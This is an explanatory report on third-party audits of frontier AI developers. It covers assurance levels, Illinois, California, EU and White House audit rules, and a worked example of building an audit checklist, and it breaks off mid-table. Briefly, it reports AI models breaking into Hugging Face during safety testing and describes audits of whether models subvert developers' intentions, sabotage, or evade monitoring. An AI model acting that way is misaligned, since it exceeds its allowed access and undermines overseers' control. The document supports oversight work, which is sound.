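# Third-party audits of frontier AI developers: how the checklists are built and what the audits find

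## What is a third-party audit of an AI developer?

In a third-party audit of an AI developer, a body independent of the company examines its claims, systems or practices against stated criteria, with access to evidence the public cannot see. Auditors have long done similar work on company accounts, aircraft and food. The practice is new in AI, and people use the word "audit" loosely. Some use it for a researcher giving a chatbot a set of hard questions, and others for an outsider reading the company's internal records and interviewing its staff.

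Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it performs no more than a year behind the best. Its definition of a developer covers companies that train such a model from scratch or significantly extend one, but not companies that only build products on another firm's model.

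Several of these companies have published a safety framework, a set of rules for which risks to test for and what to do when a model reaches a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, described the usual procedure in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Company staff first test whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, for instance by giving substantial help with a biological weapon. If it has, the company adds safeguards, and staff judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release. Because all of this happens inside the company, outsiders need access to check whether the tests were sound and whether staff followed the rules.

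### The parts of an audit

Steam boiler inspection is a simple example of third-party auditing. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) traces the German inspection body TÜV to an 1865 boiler explosion at a brewery, after which more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers.

Suppose an inspector visits such a brewery. The scope is one boiler, excluding the wiring and the cellar. The criterion is a rule that the safety valve must open before the pressure reaches ten bar. The evidence is the valve, the pressure gauge and the maintenance log. For the test, the inspector raises the pressure under controlled conditions and watches the gauge. The valve opens at eleven bar, and the inspector records this departure from the rule as a finding in a report. The remedy is a new valve, which the inspector comes back to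 check.

The scope of an AI developer's audit may be one model or the whole company. The criteria can come from the company's own safety framework, the law or good industry practice. Evidence includes the model itself, test logs, records of release decisions and interviews with staff. The criteria are the weak part at present. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Scientific American, September 2026), Krywko wrote that there was still no standard for what a rigorous audit involves.

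### Testing, verifying, auditing and rating

A model evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do. Evaluators typically give the model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Before releasing GPT-5 in 2025, for example, OpenAI had outside laboratories use their own methods to test the model's skill at computer attacks, its ability to plan laboratory work and its tendency to deceive. An evaluation produces a measurement, which becomes a finding only when someone compares it with a criterion, such as a threshold in the company's framework.

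Verification means checking whether a particular claim is true. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit, did a narrow form of this for gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI planned to let anyone download. OpenAI had retrained copies of the model to test whether a malicious actor could push it past the danger thresholds in the company's framework. METR (2025) reviewed the experiments' method and results and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI set guidelines on which recommendations were in scope, and METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement. The review could show whether the experiments supported OpenAI's conclusion, but it was not meant to cover the company's other safety work.

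An audit can include both of these activities. The auditor also checks the company against criteria, for instance by asking whether managers waited for the test results before they approved a release. Answering that question requires decision records and interviews, because testing the model can't show what the managers did.

A rating is a score that an outside body gives a company based on public documents and the company's own answers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that publishes safety ratings of AI companies, sent developers a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had commissioned outside testing before release. OpenAI listed testers including METR and the American and British government institutes. A rater can credit such an answer and compare it with other companies' answers, but would need evidence that the questionnaire does not collect to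 check how thorough the testing was.

One engagement may combine several of these. When METR tested GPT-5, it also asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist", and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) records that the answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. The answers were useful, but they were OpenAI's own statements, which are weaker evidence than the records behind them.

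Most third-party assessment so far has been model evaluation. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users, and that few examined companies' risk governance or safety culture.

### A definition, and four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define "frontier AI auditing" as verifying a developer's safety and security claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. The definition requires rigour, independence and "deep, secure access to non-public information". The risks in scope are deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

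Other definitions are wider. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) cites a recent book that defines an AI audit as a rigorous and systematic evaluation of the claims, expectations or standards that pertain to an AI system. Under that definition, a company's own staff could carry out an audit, and the audit would examine a system rather than the company. Brundage and colleagues insist that audits focus mainly on the company because a correct result about one model can mislead people about the company's other models. For example, a developer may have a well-guarded public chatbot and an internal research model with broader permissions and fewer safeguards.

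They also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The levels don't rate the company itself, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, through a remote connection; some internal documents | Most of what the company states | $300,000–600,000 |
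| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Parts of the inner workings of key systems; test logs, decision records, staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, training data, any process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
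| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware and unannounced site inspections | Very little beyond well-studied cryptography and the absence of wholly new evasion methods | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues stress that the cost figures are loose estimates. The column on trust matters most to a reader of an audit report. At AAL-1, an auditor can notice a dangerous capability that standard tests reveal, or a glaring gap between a policy and the documents that should support it, but cannot tell whether staff do what the documents describe. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, checks that the model being tested is the one customers use, and compares written policy with decision records and interviews. These checks are enough to catch negligence and hand-picked test results, but would probably miss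 a training run that the company hides.

The upper two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, are meant to catch deliberate concealment. At AAL-3 the auditor follows major training runs and releases as they happen and can account for the company's computing power. Brundage and colleagues based AAL-4 partly on the verification of arms control treaties, and they have in mind uses such as an AI safety agreement between the United States and China. Neither level was feasible when they wrote, but they thought that with large investments AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

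For now they recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. These might be, for example, companies that in the past year had a system no more than three months behind the best.

The lowest level, AAL-1, does not quite fit the definition. Brundage and colleagues write that frontier AI auditing as they define it does not yet exist, but they count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. They also concede that work at this level would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields. An auditor who accepts most of a company's statements does not have deep access in the ordinary sense, so AAL-1 is better understood as a first step towards an audit than as a full example of one.

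AAL-2 may be within reach. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training data and monitoring systems among the things they may receive, depending on the work. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months, according to Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They will examine four claims:

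- Training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it.

This resembles AAL-2 in duration and access. Its scope is narrower because all four claims concern a single risk, whereas AAL-2 also covers the company's practices more broadly.

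### The industry's narrower view

The Frontier Model Forum sees third-party assessments as a complement to a company's internal safety processes, not a replacement for them. It considers these assessments most valuable when a model is close to a danger threshold or when the company is trying a new kind of safeguard. The Forum explicitly excludes broader auditing and legal compliance checks from its discussion.

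It gives outside assessors three functions. Under "confirmation", they repeat the developer's tests, review its methods or check that its conclusions follow from its evidence. Under "robustness", they use their own methods, including attempts to break the safeguards. Under "supplementation", they provide expertise the developer lacks, which makes them closer to consultants than auditors.

The Forum's confirmation and the verification that Brundage and colleagues describe are much the same activity, but the two groups disagree about how far outsiders should go beyond it. The Forum lets developers decide when an assessment is appropriate and would give assessors only the minimum information necessary, while Brundage and colleagues want access deep enough to judge the whole company. Some practical points support the Forum's position. Internal teams know their systems best, qualified assessors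 are few, and every outsider with access to a model adds a way it could leak. But the Forum is made up of the companies that outsiders would examine, and it admits, in discussing reviews on paper, that documents show intended designs rather than what happens in operation.

An incident in July 2026 strengthens the case for the wider view. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software, during safety testing and before any release. Containing a model during testing is a matter of company practice, and an assessor who receives a finished model and test results would have little chance of seeing a weakness in that containment.

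### Who does the work

Non-profit evaluators include METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. METR takes no funding from AI companies but uses free computing credits from them. The main government assessors are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes its agreements with both as voluntary. Among commercial firms, Irregular runs cybersecurity tests for OpenAI, Vals AI builds tests of how well models perform industry-specific tasks, and Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, is placing staff inside Anthropic at Anthropic's expense.

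The field is small. Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy non-profit Fathom, estimated in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it has a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR, one of the best known, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together have more than 11,000 employees, according to a rough estimate in Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, which drew on online profiles and other public sources.

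Funding has begun to arrive. CNBC reports that in August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in commitments raised over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Vals AI grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and raised $40 million. At the costs estimated above, METR's entire 2024 income would have paid for perhaps a dozen AAL-2 audits, or one year of AAL-3 work at a handful of companies.

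Skilled auditors may be harder to find than funding. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because it cannot audit a role it does not understand. Few assessors could field such a team at one frontier developer, let alone several in the same year.

### Routine and incident-driven audits

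An auditor plans a routine audit in advance, without suspecting a fault. One example is the first Frontier Risk Report, for which METR examined the risk of AI agents causing deliberate harm inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An incident-driven audit begins because something has gone wrong and focuses on that event, as METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach did.

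## Which laws and agreements call for audits, and what must be checked?

Illinois became the first US state to require routine audits of AI developers when its governor signed a law in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits start in 2028. California regulates auditors but doesn't require developers to hire them, and New York neither regulates auditors nor requires audits. The European Union's regulator has the power to examine models directly. Six American companies have promised the White House to bring in outside assessors.

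The table compares these arrangements as of December 2026.

| Instrument | Who is examined | By whom | How often | Against what | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | An auditor the developer hires | Every year from 2028 | One section of the law, including the developer's own safety framework | The public and state officials, with redactions |
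| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Companies that choose an audit | A registered auditor, from 2029 | No set interval | State law | The client company |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | – | – | – | – |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | The European Commission or experts it appoints | When the Commission sees a need | The Act's duties, or a suspected large-scale risk | The Commission |
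| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with the most capable models | Independent external evaluators | As part of a model's risk assessment, with exceptions | The Code's rules for model evaluation | The Commission |
| White House accord | Six signatories | An auditor or evaluator the company picks | Not stated | The company's own controls | A committee of the company's board |

### Illinois: an annual audit

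The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, requires audits of "large frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must retain an auditor every year, starting January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports could appear well after January 1, 2028.

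The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which mainly requires the company to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the company's internal use of its own models and the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). These requirements concern "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The audit therefore doesn't cover emotional dependence on a chatbot, which Brundage and colleagues would include.

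The audit covers only Section 10, so it also leaves out some of the Act's own duties. Section 15 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, and Section 20 protects whistleblowers. An auditor can still examine how the company responds to incidents, because the framework has to address that, but the Act does not require the auditor to confirm that the company reported every incident it should have.

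The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, but does not need a licence. The company must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect secrets but could leave the auditor with few records to support a disputed finding.

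The signed report must contain:

- a description of whether the company has "substantially complied";
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company has given senior staff responsibility and the power to use it;
- the audit's methodology and the nature of the information reviewed;
- the names of those involved, any conflicts of interest and the procedures for managing them.

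Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify what it removes as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. They can request access to the report, but the same grounds for redaction apply. A separate provision exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom of information requests, so lawmakers apparently expected officials to hold some, but the Act does not explain how officials would get them.

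A company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a single AAL-2 audit costs about $1 million, and the smallest company covered has revenue of $500 million. The fine alone is therefore a weak reason to comply, and companies may worry more about bad publicity.

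### Which duties already read like checklist items

An auditor could put parts of the Illinois Act on a checklist almost as they stand:

- Has the company published its framework and reviewed it within the past year?
- Has it published every material change, with a justification, within 30 days?
- Does the transparency report for each new model give the release date, supported languages, intended uses and other listed details?
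- Has it sent the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another schedule it has given the state?

Except for what counts as "material", these questions are about documents and dates, so two competent auditors should record the same answers. But a company could pass all four and still release a dangerous model.

Auditors must use judgement on the harder questions. The Illinois General Assembly did not define "substantially complied" or say how to decide whether a senior safety official has real power. It told auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That phrase refers to a large body of written rules for financial controls, but, as Krywko reported, no standard yet exists for a rigorous audit of frontier AI.

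An auditor can easily check some of the promises in a company's framework. If the framework promises a test for help with biological weapons before every release, the auditor can compare the date of the test with the date of the release and record a clear result. However, the company wrote the promise. The Act requires the company to describe how it defines its thresholds but doesn't say where they should lie. An auditor has more ways to find a deviation from a demanding framework than from a vague one, which gives companies an incentive to keep their frameworks vague. The auditor might still criticize a weak framework, mainly in the detailed assessment of internal controls.

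### California and New York: no duty to be audited

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026. Neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires annual audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

On September 9, 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two further laws about auditors. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, one of them, AB 1405, allows only auditors registered with the state's Government Operations Agency to sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from January 1, 2029. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. An assessment with a different purpose, such as METR's review of sabotage risk at Anthropic, seems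 to fall outside this definition.

The independence rules are stricter than those in Illinois. An auditor may not take a job if any financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It also may not evaluate its own earlier work, or assign anyone who held material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit within the past 12 months. Illinois has no such explicit rules on past work, so a firm that helped write a developer's framework could perhaps audit it there, unless general auditing standards ruled that out.

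Each Californian report must state:

- the scope, objectives and limitations of the audit;
- the results, with supporting documentation;
- the measures needed to fix any deficiencies;
- whether the company adhered to its internal safety standards.

The auditor also signs and dates a statement of compliance and keeps the report and its supporting documents for at least ten years. The duties that Mondaq lists do not include publishing the report. The agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants are treated as already meeting some of the independence and reporting rules, which may draw accounting firms into the market.

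The second law, SB 813, creates a voluntary higher tier of auditor called Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs). An auditor earns this status by showing the agency that it has expertise in assessing AI risks and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. Each year, an IVO reports to the agency and the legislature on its own methods, governance and funding sources, rather than on the companies it examines.

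An earlier version of the bill would have given companies a much larger reward for being audited. According to the legislative digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a certified model caused injury or property damage, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This gives companies less reason to buy an audit, but it also removes the danger that a lenient certificate would shield a careless developer.

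What an IVO will check has not yet been decided. SB 813 requires the agency to convene working groups to help identify standards, and originally gave it until January 1, 2028 to set up the scheme. Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26, signed on September 18, brought forward the deadline for publishing the criteria for IVO status to May 1, 2027. Mondaq gives both May 1 and December 1, 2027 as the deadline for the register of auditors.

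The order also asked for advice on stronger measures, including stationing IVOs inside frontier companies and having them verify the companies' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that California published recommendations for new legislation on November 18, including safety and security standards and ongoing oversight of developers. These are proposals, so California still had no general audit requirement.

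New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* lists no audit among the law's main duties, which are transparency reports, incident reporting, registration, a safety framework with an annual review, and regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. The framework must address third-party evaluation, so a large developer has to explain its approach to outside testing, but no outside party has to verify that explanation.

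Virginia's legislature has so far only asked a state commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend a law. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Transparency Coalition expects a bill in early 2027 if the process goes as planned.

### The European Union: examination by the regulator

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can evaluate a model if it still lacks enough information to judge whether the company is complying with the Act after requesting documents. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, especially after a warning from its scientific panel.

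The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. It can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to fine a provider that refuses access up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This gives the Commission far more power than Illinois has, but there is no annual evaluation. A developer could go years without one if its paperwork satisfied the AI Office and no warning arose.

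The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) says more about regular outside testing. Companies can sign it voluntarily and use it to show that they meet the Act's requirements. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk commit to having qualified independent external evaluators test those models, in addition to their own staff. There are two exceptions. A company may skip the outside test for a given risk if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It may also skip the test if it has searched for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The second exception could matter a good deal because the field has only a few dozen organisations.

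The company includes any available evaluators' reports in its own report to the AI Office, and has to justify not using outside evaluators if there were none. It is easy to check that the company gave a justification, but deciding whether it is a good one, or whether an evaluator was "adequately qualified", requires judgement. The Code's outside tests are model evaluations rather than audits, so the company and the AI Office do most of the checking of whether managers followed the company's framework.

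### The White House accord: a promise by six companies

Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.) The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* commits each company to four layers of control:

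1. Internal controls monitor models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The outside assessor judges whether the controls "are operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. If it planned to review one in every hundred actions by its AI agents, an assessor could confirm that the reviews took place and report no fault, even if that was far too few.

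The companies made a more substantive commitment when they agreed to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An auditor could treat a breach like the one at Hugging Face as a clear violation of that commitment.

The accord leaves out most other details. It appoints no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, and leaves the companies to develop standards together. It has no rules on conflicts of interest, no schedule for repeat assessments and no duty to publish. Because it accepts an "auditor or evaluator", a company might comply by hiring a firm that only tests models.

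After a meeting on December 3, the White House said that the companies would hire external auditors by December 31, 2026 and have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. Independent board committees would also aim to review compliance by January 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A company may therefore hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards for the controls the auditor is supposed to assess.

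### The case for mandatory audits

Supporters of mandatory audits argue that disclosure is a weak check on developers. A false statement in a framework or risk report is hard to detect if nobody outside the company can see the records behind it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts laws like those in California and New York, which rely largely on documents that developers write about themselves, with the Illinois law, which adds independent verification.

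The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that offered input on the Illinois bill, compares AI auditors to the accounting firms that check large companies' books. It argues that investors can trust those accounts because an auditor stakes its reputation on them and a single fraud can destroy the firm. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. But the example also gives reason for caution, because Enron chose and paid its auditor, and the audit did not prevent the fraud. Illinois likewise has AI developers pay their own auditors.

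*I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a professional auditor's commentary for Federal News Network, calls for rules on who may carry out audits under the White House accord. Without them, the author argues, careful firms will lose business to less careful ones. The author has a commercial interest in such rules, but the concern is reasonable, because a company that can pick any assessor and keep the report private has little reason to pay for a demanding one.

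### The case for voluntary audits

The accord's signatories treat safe and trustworthy development as each company's own responsibility. On this view, companies already have reason to find their own faults. "They understand that they have to self-police", Trump told reporters, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*. He called the accord "morally binding" and said that the country should not "stifle" AI with restrictions. His administration also presents AI as a strategic competition with China, in which delay is a disadvantage. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president likewise praised working with AI companies over regulating them.

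A voluntary scheme has practical advantages too. The companies had dates for hiring auditors within about two months of signing, while the Illinois audits will not begin until 2028. Companies can also revise a voluntary standard quickly as they learn which checks are useful, whereas a law that fixed detailed tests today might require the wrong ones by the time it took effect.

Separate state laws could burden companies with overlapping requirements, and Levi and colleagues describe the Illinois Act as part of an "emerging patchwork". The Act addresses this by letting a developer comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, but only if the state has designated it as equivalent. To qualify, the federal measure must require independent audits and incident reporting at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. The accord does not require incident reporting, so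 it would not qualify as written.

The two sides are closer than their language suggests. All six signatories have accepted outside assessment in principle, and the accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The Illinois law is mandatory but not much stricter about substance, since both it and the accord let the company write most of the criteria. The law adds a yearly schedule, basic rules on independence, a required list of contents, publication and a penalty. These additions help people outside the company learn what the auditor found.

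Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, doubts that either approach is enough without enforcement. Outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", she said, as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A paper she co-wrote warns that the industry could capture its assessors and that audit rules could protect established companies from new competitors. It also criticizes industry proposals for concentrating on catastrophic risk, which may miss harms to civil rights. The definition in the Illinois Act has the same limit.

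The FRONTIER Act, a bill from one Democrat and one Republican in the US House, would place outside evaluators inside frontier companies. Broadband Breakfast reports that OpenAI supports it. Other bipartisan proposals include mandatory audits, tests before release and ways to shut down dangerous systems. Tam reports in *United States* that none had become law by late November 2026.

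## How is an audit checklist built?

The Illinois law requires auditors to check whether a company follows its own safety framework, but it does not explain how to turn the framework's promises into questions with clear answers. Auditors can't borrow a finished checklist, because Brundage and colleagues found that none is both widely accepted and detailed enough. Until standards exist, auditors and companies have to write the checklists themselves. In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators called for standards for independent evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute offers to help developers establish best practice that could later inform technical standards.

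In an invented example, a developer promises in its safety framework to test every new model for dangerous capabilities before staff may use it. An auditor checks whether the company kept this promise over the past year. The company's log lists 12 models put into internal use, and 10 of them have a test report dated before that use began. The obvious compliance rate is 10 of 12, or 83 per cent. That figure depends on several decisions by the auditor, and other reasonable decisions would lead to a different one.

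### Splitting the promise into claims

The promise contains several claims, and a company can keep one while breaking another. Suppose the auditor asks only whether the company tested its models before use. A model with a late test and a model with a test for biological risks alone would both get a "no", although the company would need to fix different things. The auditor therefore writes a separate item for each claim:

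- The company tested each new model.
- Each test covered every dangerous capability that the framework lists.
- Staff gained access only after the test was complete.

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, distinguish compliance, which means that the company follows its framework, from adequacy, which means that the framework and the way the company carries it out are enough to control the risk. A company that promises only "a test" can comply by running a poor one. An auditor who wants to judge the test's quality needs a criterion from somewhere else, such as good practice in the field, and should name it in the report.

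Some promises are too loose to test. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's framework of the time, under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions. Anthropic would have kept that commitment whether or not it consulted anyone. The researchers suggest rewriting such clauses so that a specified event obliges the company to consult an expert. OpenAI's first framework posed a different problem. OpenAI described the risk thresholds in it as "speculative", so an auditor would have struggled to decide which version to apply.

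### Fixing the population

The population is everything an item applies to, in this case a set of models and a set of months. The auditor must first decide what counts as a new model. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers keep many versions besides the public one, including training checkpoints, internal research models, preview builds for partners and models adapted for particular customers. Suppose the company in the example also retrained eight older models and gave them to staff without new tests. If the auditor counts these as new, the result falls to 10 of 20, or 50 per cent, although the company's conduct is the same.

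The period an audit covers affects its findings in the same way. If both untested models went into use in August, an audit of January to June would find no failures.

The log is also poor evidence that every model was logged, since a model that staff left out can't show up as a failure. The auditor can compare the log with records the company keeps for other purposes, such as its accounts of computing use or lists of who has access to which model.

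### Naming the evidence and writing the test

Homewood and colleagues sort evidence into four tiers:

- **Structural** evidence concerns how the company intends to govern itself, and includes organisation charts and board minutes.
- **Procedural** evidence concerns how it puts its policies into practice, and includes internal reports and approval emails.
- **Operational** evidence concerns daily work, and includes staff interviews and direct observation.
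- **Technical** evidence comes from the models and the systems around them, and includes system logs and the reviewer's own tests.

Technical evidence generally supports the most confident findings, but a leak of it could also do the most damage.

For the 12 models, the auditor could use the date printed on each test report or the time the company's systems recorded the end of the test. An employee can backdate a report, but altering a system record without leaving a trace is usually harder. "First use" is just as ambiguous, since it could mean the manager's approval or the first entry in the access log. If the item doesn't name the exact records, two competent auditors may choose different ones and reach different results.

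The auditor can now write the audit test. For each model, the auditor compares the time of the first staff access with the time the last required test finished. The result is a pass if the required test finished first, and a fail if it finished later or never took place. If the company can't produce one of the records, the result is "not determined".

The auditor also needs a rule for the undetermined cases. Without one, the company could withhold the records of the two untested models and score 10 of 10. Homewood and colleagues would let a reviewer report that the information was insufficient. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, which means counting the missing evidence against the company.

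### Setting the pass mark and weighing severity

The auditor then compares the 10 of 12 with a pass mark. The company promised to test "every" model, so the natural pass mark is 100 per cent, and the company fails. An auditor who accepted some slippage might set the mark at 80 per cent, and the company would pass. An auditor could perhaps defend either mark under the Illinois standard of "substantially complied". Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, in which the auditor records the questions, measures and criteria for success before seeing any results. This is meant to stop auditors from choosing the mark that gives the verdict they want.

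The rating scale needs the same care. Homewood and colleagues mention one with three levels: compliant, partially compliant and noncompliant. This gives more detail than pass or fail, but "partially compliant" could describe a result of either 11 out of 12 or 2 out of 12 unless the auditor sets limits for it.

A count also gives every failure the same weight. Suppose one of the untested models only sorts customer requests and is much weaker than models the company has already tested. The other is the company's most capable model, and staff used it for three weeks before anyone tested it. Each accounts for one-twelfth of the score, but the second failure is far more serious.

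Auditors deal with this by rating each finding for severity. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives a sample finding about a company that deleted incident data before investigators could use it. The finding is rated "medium" and includes the likely impact, a recommendation to keep data from flagged sessions for longer, management's response and the person responsible. Staff can act on a finding in this form much more easily than on a score of 83 per cent.

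### Combining the results

Suppose a company passes nine of the ten items on a checklist but fails the one on testing its most capable model before use. Its average is 90 per cent. Even if the auditor gives the failed item three times the weight of each other item, the company earns 9 of 12 points, or 75 per cent, which many readers would consider decent. On a longer list, one failure lowers the average even less. One rating of safety frameworks has 65 criteria, and on a list of that length a single failed item lowers an unweighted average by only about 1.5 percentage points.

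Galdon Clavell (2024), in *Proposal for Algo-scores*, finds the same flaw in Nutri-Score, a label that grades food from A to E. A product gets up to ten points each for energy, sugar, saturated fat and salt, and loses up to five each for fibre, protein and similar benefits. A lower total earns a better grade, so a manufacturer can offset some of the sugar by adding fibre. Galdon Clavell argues that this would not work for AI because good practices could "compensate" for bad ones. In the example, the company's excellent record-keeping would make up for its failure to test its most capable model, although the records don't make that model safer.

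With a minimum requirement, the auditor decides in advance which items are critical, and a company that fails any of them can't pass overall, however high its average score. Galdon Clavell describes an AI ethics label, proposed in 2019, that used minimum requirements and gave separate ratings for six values, including privacy and reliability. The label did not catch on, and Galdon Clavell suspects that companies had little incentive to use it.

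Minimum requirements also have drawbacks. A careful company can fail because of one badly worded critical item, and every company has a reason to argue that few items are critical. Minimum requirements still seem a better choice than a total score for frontier AI, where a single failure could cause most of the harm. An auditor could also publish the result of every item without a total, but this makes companies harder to compare.

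### Four depths of testing

So far the auditor has checked whether staff followed a procedure. An item about the same promise can be shallower or deeper than that.

In a document check, the auditor asks only whether a policy exists, and in a procedure check, whether staff followed it. In a control check, the auditor examines whether the safeguard works. Here the safeguard is the test, so the auditor asks whether it could have detected a dangerous capability. In an outcome check, the auditor asks whether the promise achieved its purpose, which is to keep staff from using a dangerous model without suitable precautions.

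Suppose the auditor carries out all four. In four of the ten early tests, the company's testers did not give the model the software tools it would have in normal use, so they may have underestimated what it could do. So only 6 of the 12 models had an adequate test before staff used them. The auditor then retests all 12 with better methods. Eleven are below the company's danger threshold, but the most capable model can carry out serious computer attacks, and staff used it for three weeks without extra precautions.

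| Type of check | Question | Main evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Does the company have a policy of testing before internal use? | The safety framework | Yes (100%) |
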